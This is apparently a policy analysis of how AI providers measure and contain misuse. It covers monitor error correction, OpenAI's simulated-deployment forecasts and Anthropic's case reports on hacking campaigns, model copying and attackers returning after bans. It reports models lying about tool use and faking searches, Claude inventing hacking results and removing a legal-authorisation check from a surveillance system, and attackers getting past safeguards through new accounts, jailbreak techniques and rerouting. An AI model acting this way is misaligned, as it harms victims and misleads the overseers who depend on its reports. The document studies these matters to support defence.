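In each of the last two periods, about 3.5 per cent of banned users appealed, but successful appeals rose from about 1.2 to 3.7 per thousand bans. This suggests that Anthropic was banning more broadly and banning more people by mistake, which would explain part of the increase in bans. The number of mistakes is unknown, because most banned users never appeal and some valid appeals may be rejected.

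Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came from users who broke its access rules by reselling access or using Claude in unsupported countries. The article relies on a newspaper's account of the company's filing for its planned share listing. Unusually, the estimate gives rule-breaking as a share of a total. But it would include someone in an unsupported country who pays to use Claude for homework, and leave out a fraudster with a free account in a supported country.

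### Prevalence from random samples

Some social media companies, including Meta and YouTube, have published estimates of prevalence, the share of views that go to material that breaks their rules. Reviewers check the posts or videos in a random sample of views. These estimates avoid the ambiguity of ban counts because the sample doesn't depend on what the company's detectors caught. If harmful posts double, the estimate should double too, but it should stay the same if only detection improves.

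The method is harder to apply to a chatbot. Reviewers can often judge a post from its content, but many harmful requests to a chatbot look innocent. View counts also give some idea of how many people a harmful post reached, whereas a chatbot's answer may have a single reader, who then uses it to harm someone outside the provider's view.

When Anthropic introduced its Transparency Hub, it listed banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, reports to NCMEC and government requests for data as its metrics. None of them measures how common misuse is. No AI provider appears to publish regular estimates of misuse based on random samples of use, as social media companies do for harmful content.

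Such a sample would have to be large. If 25 in every 100,000 sessions are misuse, a random sample of 100,000 would usually contain between 15 and 35 cases. One reviewer who read 100 sessions a day would need about four working years to get through it. A monitor can read the sessions instead, but the provider then has to correct for the monitor's errors. With prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F, the share of sessions that the monitor flags is

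flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F

The first term is the misuse it catches, and the second is the harmless sessions it flags by mistake. Solving for π gives

true prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a monitor with a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.10 per cent flags 0.12 per cent of sessions, the prevalence of misuse is 0.0002 / 0.799, or about 0.025 per cent. In a million sessions, the monitor raises 1,200 flags, of which about 1,000 are false. The other 200 are 80 per cent of the misuse, so about 250 sessions involve misuse.

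If the false-positive rate is really 0.11 per cent, about 1,100 of the flags are false and only 100 are correct. The estimate then falls to 125 cases, or about 0.0125 per cent. An error of one in 10,000 harmless sessions therefore halves the estimated prevalence. To measure the false-positive rate to within that margin at 95 per cent confidence, the provider would need to test the monitor on about 380,000 sessions known to be harmless.

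The provider can avoid this test by having reviewers check a random sample of the flags. If a sixth of the sampled flags are correct, about 200 of the 1,200 flags are real cases, whatever the false-positive rate. But the provider still needs to know the monitor's recall to estimate how many cases it missed. If recall is 40 per cent instead of 80, the total number of cases is about 500 instead of 250.

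Recall is hard to measure on real traffic. In the example with 250 cases, the 50 the monitor missed are spread over nearly a million unflagged sessions, so reviewers would have to read about 20,000 of those sessions to find one. Testing the monitor on a prepared set takes much less work, but the set contains only the kinds of misuse its makers thought of. The monitor will probably have higher recall on such a set than on real misuse, and if so, a provider that relies on the test result will underestimate prevalence.

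### OpenAI's simulated deployments

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the closest thing to a published prevalence study from an AI company. The researchers, all at OpenAI, wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave once the public was using it. They took random conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer.

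Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forms of compliance with harmful requests, such as help with violent crime, while others, such as lying about the use of a tool, were unrelated to misuse. After each release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compared the results with their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million real conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

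The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They therefore couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the outcomes. The table shows some of the new forecasts as cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
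|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts for wrongdoing were very accurate, but the forecast for the calculator trick was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

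The simulation was best at predicting large changes. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while a standard test built from difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. After seeing the results, the researchers corrected two mistakes in their comparison data, and both corrections made their method look worse.

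The method's most useful feature for assessing control is that it can hold users' requests constant. In real use, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 25.0 cases per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to 15.9 with GPT-5.4, which could have happened because fewer people asked for it. In the simulation, both models answered requests from the same period and the rate fell from 26.2 to 15.9, so the change in the model probably accounts for most of the drop. This comparison measures control relative to the previous model.

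The study still measures what models did and provides little information about what users intended. An answer about picking locks may count as help with wrongdoing even if the user is a curious teenager, while a translation for a scammer does not. The study also excludes requests that the model refused, so its rates can't show how many people attempted misuse.

The rates are also not corrected for grader errors. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would produce 10 false cases per 100,000 answers, almost as many as the 11.4 recorded for non-violent wrongdoing. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier work, but acknowledge that the measurements may be imperfect.

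Their main sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, the programming tool Codex and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. Offenders could well be more common in some of these. Of the 832 accounts Anthropic's researchers studied, 80 per cent had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's counterpart to Codex.

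The method in its present form can't reliably detect very rare harms. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, so a simulation of a million would have less than a 10 per cent chance of containing one. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, although this wouldn't help with dangers that arise only from abilities earlier models lacked.

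### Who can check the figures

Outsiders can repeat part of OpenAI's study without the company's private data. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their chats. They had three newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

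This is a reasonable check on a company's claims about how its models behave, but it is much less useful for estimating misuse. The conversations are old, and people planning a crime would presumably avoid a service that published their chats.

The law requires some disclosure, such as Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers content moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude's website. The report gives regulators figures in a standard format, but Anthropic compiles them from its own records. Even in that format, a count of enforcement actions is as ambiguous a measure of misuse as a count of bans.

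To check a prevalence estimate properly, an auditor would need to have independent reviewers label a random sample of all the provider's traffic, including API and business accounts. The auditor would also need the monitor's flags for the same sessions, a record of when its threshold changed, the total number of sessions, and the reasons for bans. Data linking accounts to the same person would show whether 1,000 bans involved 1,000 people or one person who kept opening new accounts. Much of this information is private, so the auditor would probably have to work inside the provider's systems and publish only totals.

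Evidence from victims provides a partial check on providers' records without access to their traffic. Suppose investigators such as Mandiant find 50 attacks that used a company's model, and the company had already caught 20 of them. That would suggest the company catches about 40 per cent of such attacks. If it caught 400 in the same period, the total would be about 1,000.

Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. The calculation assumes that the company and the investigators find attacks independently, but in practice they share leads, and both notice clumsy attacks more easily. Both problems inflate the overlap, so the true number of attacks would probably be higher than 1,000.

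## Case reports on stopping misuse after it is found

By the time an operator detects misuse, the attacker may already have done a lot of harm, and a ban may not stop the misuse. Most of the public evidence on what happens before and after a ban comes from case reports by Anthropic and OpenAI. These selected cases help show what a ban can and can't stop, but they can't show how quickly either company usually acts.

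### Measuring containment

Five measures describe how well an operator contains misuse:

- Time to detection is the time from the first misuse until the operator notices it.
- Time to containment is the further time until the operator has shut the attacker out.
- Harm before containment is the damage the attacker does during both periods.
- Return is the attacker's reappearance on the same service, usually with a new account.
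- Displacement also includes moves to other models or tools, which the operator can rarely see.

Suppose an attacker harms 10 victims a week, the operator finds and bans them after three weeks, and they return after half of all bans. The first round produces 30 victims. A second round happens half the time, so it adds 15 on average, a third adds 7.5, and so on, for a total of 60. With h victims a week, T weeks until each ban and a probability r of return,

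expected victims = hT / (1 − r)

Halving the time to detection reduces the expected total to 30, while halving the chance of return reduces it to 40. Halving the chance of return is more effective when the attacker returns after more than two thirds of bans. If the attacker returned after 90 per cent of bans, for example, the total would be 300. Halving the detection time would then reduce it to 150, while halving the chance of return would reduce it to about 55.

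An operator's own figures can improve without reducing the total number of victims. Suppose each ban has a one-in-four chance of making an attacker quit, and otherwise the attacker continues, either on the same service or on a rival that takes just as long to find them. The attacker will then go through four rounds and harm 120 people on average. If the operator halves the chance of return by driving attackers to the rival for good, the expected number of victims on its own service falls from 60 to 40, but the total across both services is still 120.

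The formula assumes that harm builds up evenly. This is roughly true of a scam that finds new victims every week, but not of data theft, because a thief can copy a company's entire customer database in an afternoon.

### Five operations

Anthropic labels the groups it tracks with the letters GTG and a number. GTG-20006, a Russian-linked espionage group, spied mainly on Ukrainian and other European governments and on makers of military drones. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to do most of the work of breaking into companies and government agencies.

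The table also includes the extortionists who attacked other organisations with a stolen AI access key and are suspected of ties to ShinyHunters, and a campaign to copy Claude's outputs that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba. The last case is Stop News, the Russian propaganda operation that returned to ChatGPT after a ban.

| Operation | Time to detection | Time to containment | Harm before containment | Return or displacement |
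|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Not given | Not given | More than 20 organisations targeted, and email taken from at least eight | Not given |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Not given | Not given, but one stolen key worked for about three weeks | More than a terabyte taken from one company, and data on about 200 client organisations from another | Not given |
| Alibaba | Not given | Not given | More than 151 million exchanges in three months | Quick return through other accounts |
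| GTG-1002 | Not given | About ten days | About 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins | Not given |
| Stop News | Not given | Not given | Small audiences | Return after a disruption in 2024, and use of other companies' video tools |

The column for time to detection is empty. Anthropic could presumably find the first harmful request in an account's logs, unless the customer's agreement ruled out storing conversations. Without that date, outsiders can't tell how long an attacker was active before the company caught them.

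### How long attackers had

Dates in two other cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report put rough limits on how long the misuse lasted. In one, a Russia-based team started using Claude to program a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted up to August, so the team had at most about 15 weeks before it was disrupted.

The other case is a network of about 70 fake news sites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. The network showed signs of coordination on 11 September 2025. The report covers disruptions from December onwards, so if Anthropic noticed those signs the same day, at least eleven weeks passed before the ban. The network published at least 8,913 articles, but most of those Anthropic found had drawn little response from real readers, so the delay probably did little harm.

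The GTG-1002 campaign has the clearest record of how long containment took. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, but it does say that the attackers, who claimed to be testing their targets' security, went unnoticed for long enough to launch it.

Ten days is a long time for an automated attack. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. The human operators spent no more than 20 minutes on either step. Attackers whose account stayed open for all ten days would have had time for 40 consecutive six-hour extractions, although the bans presumably reduced their capacity over that time.

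A slow investigation can still be worthwhile if it finds accounts that a quick ban would miss. In the invented example, suppose the operator waits ten days after detection before banning anyone, and the attacker continues at full speed. The time until each ban rises from 21 to 31 days, and the expected number of victims rises from 60 to about 89. The wait reduces the expected number of victims only if finding all the attacker's accounts lowers the chance of return from 50 per cent to below about 26 per cent. Banning accounts one by one, as Anthropic did, leads to fewer victims in the meantime but warns the attacker.

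The ShinyHunters affiliates were faster still. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Detecting misuse within a day would be a large improvement on the three weeks that the stolen AI key remained usable, but it would still be too late to prevent a three-hour takeover and would mainly protect later victims. Anthropic doesn't say whether the three weeks ended because it noticed the misuse, the owner cancelled the key, or the attackers had finished with it.

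### What they did in that time

There are more figures for harm, but they measure different things. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes GTG-20006's campaign as having "hit" more than 20 organisations. That is an exaggeration, because Anthropic's count includes organisations that the group had only scouted or that appeared only in its plans. The confirmed thefts were still serious. The group took more than 300,000 identity records from one North African government agency, along with registry data on over half a million companies.

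Counts of stolen records are also a poor measure of a theft's consequences. A stolen identity record might never be useful to anyone, while one email from a drone manufacturer could affect a battle. Anthropic can see what attackers did through Claude, but not what a foreign intelligence service did with the results.

Even what happened through Claude can be hard to establish. During GTG-1002's campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings to its operators and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. Counting successes from these conversations would therefore have given too high a total. Anthropic avoided this by reporting only the few break-ins it had validated, which may be an undercount. Anthropic also had to correct its shorter account of the campaign the day after publication, because it had described thousands of requests per second when the rate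 at busy times was often several per second.

OpenAI had a similar difficulty with a fake dating agency that targeted Indonesian men. OpenAI judged that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, including reports on staff performance. Scam workers may well inflate such reports to please a supervisor.

Alibaba's campaign is the easiest to count because the misuse took place entirely within Claude. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 a day per account. Over the three months it used many more accounts, with nearly 5,000 in one of its two main pools. Dividing the three-month total by 3,500 therefore overstates a typical account's activity.

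The harm from the copying is more debatable. Part of the loss is commercial, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in stopping competitors from training on its model's answers. Anthropic also argues that a copied model can gain dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. If so, the harm from copying done before containment depends on what people later do with Alibaba's models, and counting exchanges doesn't measure that.

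### Attackers who come back or go elsewhere

When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The ban closed many accounts, but the copying continued. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts at once.

Some attackers prepare for bans. One man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expected him to try to open more after it closed them. OpenAI says scam centres also tend to start again after a disruption, with a few changes to avoid detection. In one case, WhatsApp banned the chat groups that a scam centre used to attract investors. The scammers then wrote messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them, presumably to keep their existing victims.

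The most detailed account of a banned operator returning involves a platform that gave life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Some of its users were working on a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The scientists' intent is unclear, and such research can also help with vaccines. Anthropic's classifier blocked these requests in May 2026, and after an investigation the company banned all the associated accounts. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform further using new subscriptions under different identities.

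The platform's developer also began sending more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse, and built a test that failed if any of those requests reached Claude. The test is unusually clear evidence of displacement because it had no other purpose. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had presented as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose those models expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker.

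Actors sometimes use several models for reasons other than displacement. A propagandist, probably Russian, wrote articles with ChatGPT and made pictures with Google's Gemini while the ChatGPT account was still open. The user may have preferred Gemini for images. OpenAI found that the same actor was involved in an influence operation it had disrupted in 2024 and in one that Anthropic exposed in 2025. The actor might have moved to Claude because of OpenAI's ban, or might have used both models all along.

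In another case, ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead anyway. The attackers may not have needed a replacement for ChatGPT. The same reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the organisation ran on its own computers, and an organisation of that size could probably have written the plan by hand.

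Displacement can still reduce harm if the user moves to a less capable model. One researcher in a country where Claude isn't available spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. Anthropic estimates that they provided mostly clerical help, far less than a stronger model could have given. The user probably lost a lot of capability by switching, unlike Zhipu, which moved to another company's leading model.

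None of these cases gives the probability of return, r, in the formula. If a provider doesn't recognise a returning attacker, it counts them as a new offender, which makes r look too low. But published cases make r look too high because they leave out attackers who give up. To estimate r, a provider would have to track every attacker it banned in a given month and publish how many it found again, along with how reliably it recognised those who returned.

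### What remains after a disruption

Both companies often say that they "disrupted" an operation. In its section on weapons, Anthropic defines this as banning every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". Anthropic can check that it banned the accounts, but the claim that this shut down the whole operation is about events outside Claude, and some of Anthropic's own cases contradict it.

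One case involved a weapons group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic then banned its accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked offline and without Claude.

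In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a check for legal authorisation from the part of the system that writes reports on individual phone numbers. The finished system runs on the service's own computers with a local AI model. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban interrupted the consultant's design work but did not stop the system from being used.

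Stolen data also outlasts a ban. GTG-20006 will still have the identity records it stole, and a lone activist who attacked European political organisations had already put a searchable collection of personal data on the dark web. GTG-1002 seems to have passed its access to victims' networks to other teams, which could have continued spying without Claude even after its accounts were closed. The victims had to know about the break-in before they could remove the intruders, so Anthropic's notifications may have prevented more harm than the bans.

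A ban therefore works best against misuse that needs continuing help. A scammer who can't write Indonesian needs a new translation for every message, so each day without a model hinders the scam. The Yemeni group could no longer ask Claude to diagnose failed tests, but it kept everything it had already built.

Closing an account does more to stop misuse when the misuse is detected early. Anthropic banned a commercial surveillance company's account while the company's system for profiling Iranian social media users was still being piloted, and found no evidence that the company had used the system's later stages against real people. The ban may have come close to stopping the operation, though the company could have continued with another model.

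### Withdrawing the service

An operator can also withdraw a model, or one of its functions, from everyone. In the invented example, doing so permanently at the first detection would eliminate the chance of the attacker returning and reduce the expected number of victims from 60 to 30, the same number as if the detection time were halved. Withdrawal can't help the 30 people the attacker harmed in the first three weeks, and it doesn't stop attackers who move to a rival's model.

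Withdrawing a service to stop misuse also takes it away from some of the people the withdrawal is meant to protect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. OpenAI did not publish its method, and the estimate compares numbers of uses rather than money saved or lost. One successful scam may do more harm than three correct warnings prevent. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, withdrawing ChatGPT to stop fraud would remove a common defence against fraud.

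Anthropic considered the same question after GTG-1002 and gave a similar answer, that the abilities that helped the attackers are also crucial for defence. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case. This is a good argument against abolishing such models, but a weaker one for offering every ability to every customer, since investigators could use a model that the public can't.

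Attackers have found ways around partial withdrawals. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, yet many of the operations in its September 2026 report came from those countries, through services that disguised the users' location or resold access. The restriction may still have kept out many less determined people, who wouldn't appear in a report on misuse. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, the bird flu researcher switched to Haiku 4.5.

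Measuring the effect of withdrawing a function requires counting the harm before and after, preferably using a source outside the company. If victims reported 100 cases a week involving a service before it withdrew the function and 40 afterwards, the fall would be 60 per cent. But some of the misuse may have moved to other tools, so the same kind of harm from those tools would also have to be counted. If those cases rose from 50 to 90 a week, the total would have fallen only from 150 to 130, or by 13 per cent.

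### Whether one case helps with the next

Providers answer that a late ban is still useful because each case helps them improve their safeguards and warn others. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber attacks and began work on a system to detect automated attacks earlier. It also used what it learned from investigating weapons projects to inform its safeguards, and has since launched classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives.

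These changes to the safeguards don't by themselves show that misuse fell. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the method it first saw in the GTG-1002 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The spread doesn't prove that the new classifiers failed, since many more people may have tried. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This is somewhat encouraging, but the general public has no access to Mythos, and the finding covers only misuse that Anthropic could detect.

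Attackers also learn from experience. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting it to reveal its reasoning. Claude resisted the vast majority, but the company then ran a larger copying campaign using the few that had worked.

There is better evidence that warnings help, because some cases can be followed from one company to the next. OpenAI told Anthropic about an offender who had returned to OpenAI's service, and Anthropic investigated and found a person in Kenya who was using Claude to mass-produce political posts. A lead from Meta started OpenAI's investigation of the propagandist who also used Gemini, and Meta removed the Facebook pages that had carried the articles. An outside research group's tip led Anthropic to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. Without these tips, the companies might have noticed the misuse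 later or not at all.

Governments can spread warnings further. In the same week as Anthropic's September report, three American security agencies issued a joint advisory on the copying of AI models, according to CyberScoop. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic's evidence prompted the advisory.

The Stop News operation comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, observed that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports on it. OpenAI saw the same change in its records when the operation returned. VIGINUM's observation is valuable because it came from outside OpenAI, but neither source gives a count.

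The operation also replaced some of what it had lost. By January 2025, about three months after OpenAI's report, its TikTok account was showing an AI-generated newsreader that OpenAI's models don't appear to have made. The account and a matching YouTube channel each reached about 1,900 followers, and the YouTube channel's 50 videos had about 255,000 views in total. The operation's main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025. OpenAI found no sign that the videos spread further. But it had also concluded that the original operation's partnerships with British websites were probably fictional, so the audience may have been small before the ban as well as after it. If so, the ban had little harm to prevent.

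## Comparing hosted, restricted and open-weight release

Anthropic and OpenAI could ban these attackers and update their classifiers because the misuse took place on computers the companies ran or rented. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these options. A developer that reserves the riskiest functions for vetted customers keeps all of these options and gains a few more.

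Toby Shevlane named this approach in *Structured Access* (2022). He argued that developers should let people use an AI system without handing them the software. The developer then has to limit what users can do with the system and stop them from getting around those limits by altering or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane expected cloud services to do this best, because software on a user's own machine is much harder to protect. He wanted safe uses, but not dangerous ones, to remain widely available, which neither full publication nor secrecy can achieve.

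### What a developer can still do after release

| Power | Hosted, open to the public | Hosted, riskiest functions for vetted users | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| See use | Yes, unless it has agreed not to store conversations | Yes, and it knows who is using the riskiest functions | No |
| Refuse a request | Yes, through the model and separate classifiers | Yes, with different limits for different users | Only through training, which users can undo |
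| Ban a user | Yes, though the user may return under another name | Yes, and a banned user must pass vetting again to regain the riskiest functions | No |
| Repair a weakness | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, for everyone at once | It can publish a better version, but old copies remain |
| Withdraw the system | Yes | Yes, or only the risky functions | It can stop distributing the model, but can't recall copies |

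The table shows what a developer can do, which may differ from what it manages to do. A company that runs another developer's open-weight model as a service can also monitor and ban its own customers, but those customers can download the model and run it themselves. Many governments worry about open models for this reason, according to the University of Oxford (2025).

### Two restricted releases

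OpenAI announced limits on GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026, after rating it the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model's cyber capabilities as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

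OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public but at first reserve advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. Other defenders would get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk face stricter limits than ordinary ones, so the same model has at least three sets of permissions.

In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the effect of the classifiers and monitoring that OpenAI adds.

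OpenAI still forbids trusted users to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. But outsiders cannot easily judge how well OpenAI chooses these users. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

Anthropic released one model in two forms on the same day. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has classifiers that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser limits and is for vetted people and organisations. At launch, only certain American organisations could use it, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). The successor to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available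 to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The classifiers fired consistently throughout Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. This is a claim about control relative to an older model.

The claim depends on the safeguards holding. Without them, the same weights produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic considers a jailbreak of Fable 5.1 extremely difficult but not impossible.

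The claim also fits badly with Anthropic's decision to let everyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reasons that defenders are more likely than attackers to have the code. That is reasonable for a bank's private software, but anyone can read open-source code.

Anthropic also sells some of Mythos 5.1's ability in a narrower form. Every Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, to scan code for flaws and suggest patches for a person to review, but customers can't give the model arbitrary tasks through this product.

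### Why Anthropic found so little misuse of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit copying. Their strong safeguards may be one reason, and Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills is some direct evidence for this. But at least four other explanations could account for much of the difference.

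One explanation is that attackers had little time. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, the same day Axios published *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and the threat report stops at the end of August. The public therefore had Fable 5 for at most 12 of the roughly 39 weeks the report covers. Investigations also take time, so misuse that began in August might not appear until a later report.

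Price may have mattered too. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* gives a price of $50 per million output tokens, twice that of Opus 4.8. A 100-token scam message would still cost only half a cent, so few scammers would be priced out, and those using a stolen access key would pay nothing. But scammers who do pay have no reason to pay double when a cheaper model translates equally well.

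Mythos also had few users. About 200 organisations were in the trusted partner programme in June, according to eWeek. Even if none of them misused the model, the rate of misuse among such organisations could be as high as 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

No figure is available for Fable's share of all use, which affects how likely it is to appear in published cases. Suppose Anthropic had published 30 independent cases, spread across its models in proportion to use. The chance that none involved Fable would be about 40 per cent if it accounted for 3 per cent of use, but only about 4 per cent if it accounted for 10 per cent.

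Finally, Anthropic may have missed some misuse, or recorded it under another model. When Fable hands a flagged request to Opus 4.8, Opus writes the answer, so an investigator might list the case as misuse of Opus.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | Attempts per 100,000 sessions on Fable and Opus in the same weeks, and the share that succeeded |
| Shorter exposure | Cases per week since launch, compared with Opus models at the same age |
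| Higher price | Misuse rates among users who don't pay, such as key thieves, and before and after a price cut |
| Fewer users | Accounts and sessions for each model |
| Missed detection | Independent review of random sessions from each model, with a record of which model the user chose |

Many attempts and few successes on Fable would be good evidence that the safeguards work. Few attempts would be harder to interpret, because attackers who expect a refusal may not try. To separate this deterrent effect from that of price, Anthropic would need to know why attackers chose other models, as it did with Zhipu.

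Comparing Fable with Mythos wouldn't settle the question, even though they have the same weights, because both their safeguards and their users differ. Anthropic vetted those who can use Mythos directly. The September release doesn't isolate the effect of price either. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates a 25 per cent fall in cost, but the company changed the safeguards in the same release. A better test would be to assign accounts at random to slightly different classifier thresholds, at least for milder harms, and compare how much misuse succeeded.

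### Filtering what an open-weight model learns

The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of its safety work before release. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained without text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore the missing knowledge.

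Later work suggests this was too optimistic. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that a training run of that length would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable data. The team, which included researchers from AISI, then tested filtering on protein language models. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. Developers usually publish the models' weights.

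Maiwald and colleagues trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. They trained some on the full dataset and others on versions with viral proteins removed. The exclusions ranged from only the proteins of viruses that infect humans to all viral proteins and their close relatives. They then compared the models' performance on viral and non-viral proteins.

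Removing all viral proteins from the largest model's training data lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 across 31 viral datasets, but hardly changed it across 186 non-viral datasets. When scaled up from the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models gained only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins.

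Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss, while the correlation for the family that includes influenza fell by only 0.018.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the proteins excluded from their original training. This restored almost all the lost performance, but larger models needed more computation. In one of their tests, recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations) for the model with 150 million parameters and 4.1 to 4.6 for the one with 650 million. The largest model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, costing $47 to $79. It needed less than 0.5 per cent as much data as the original training.

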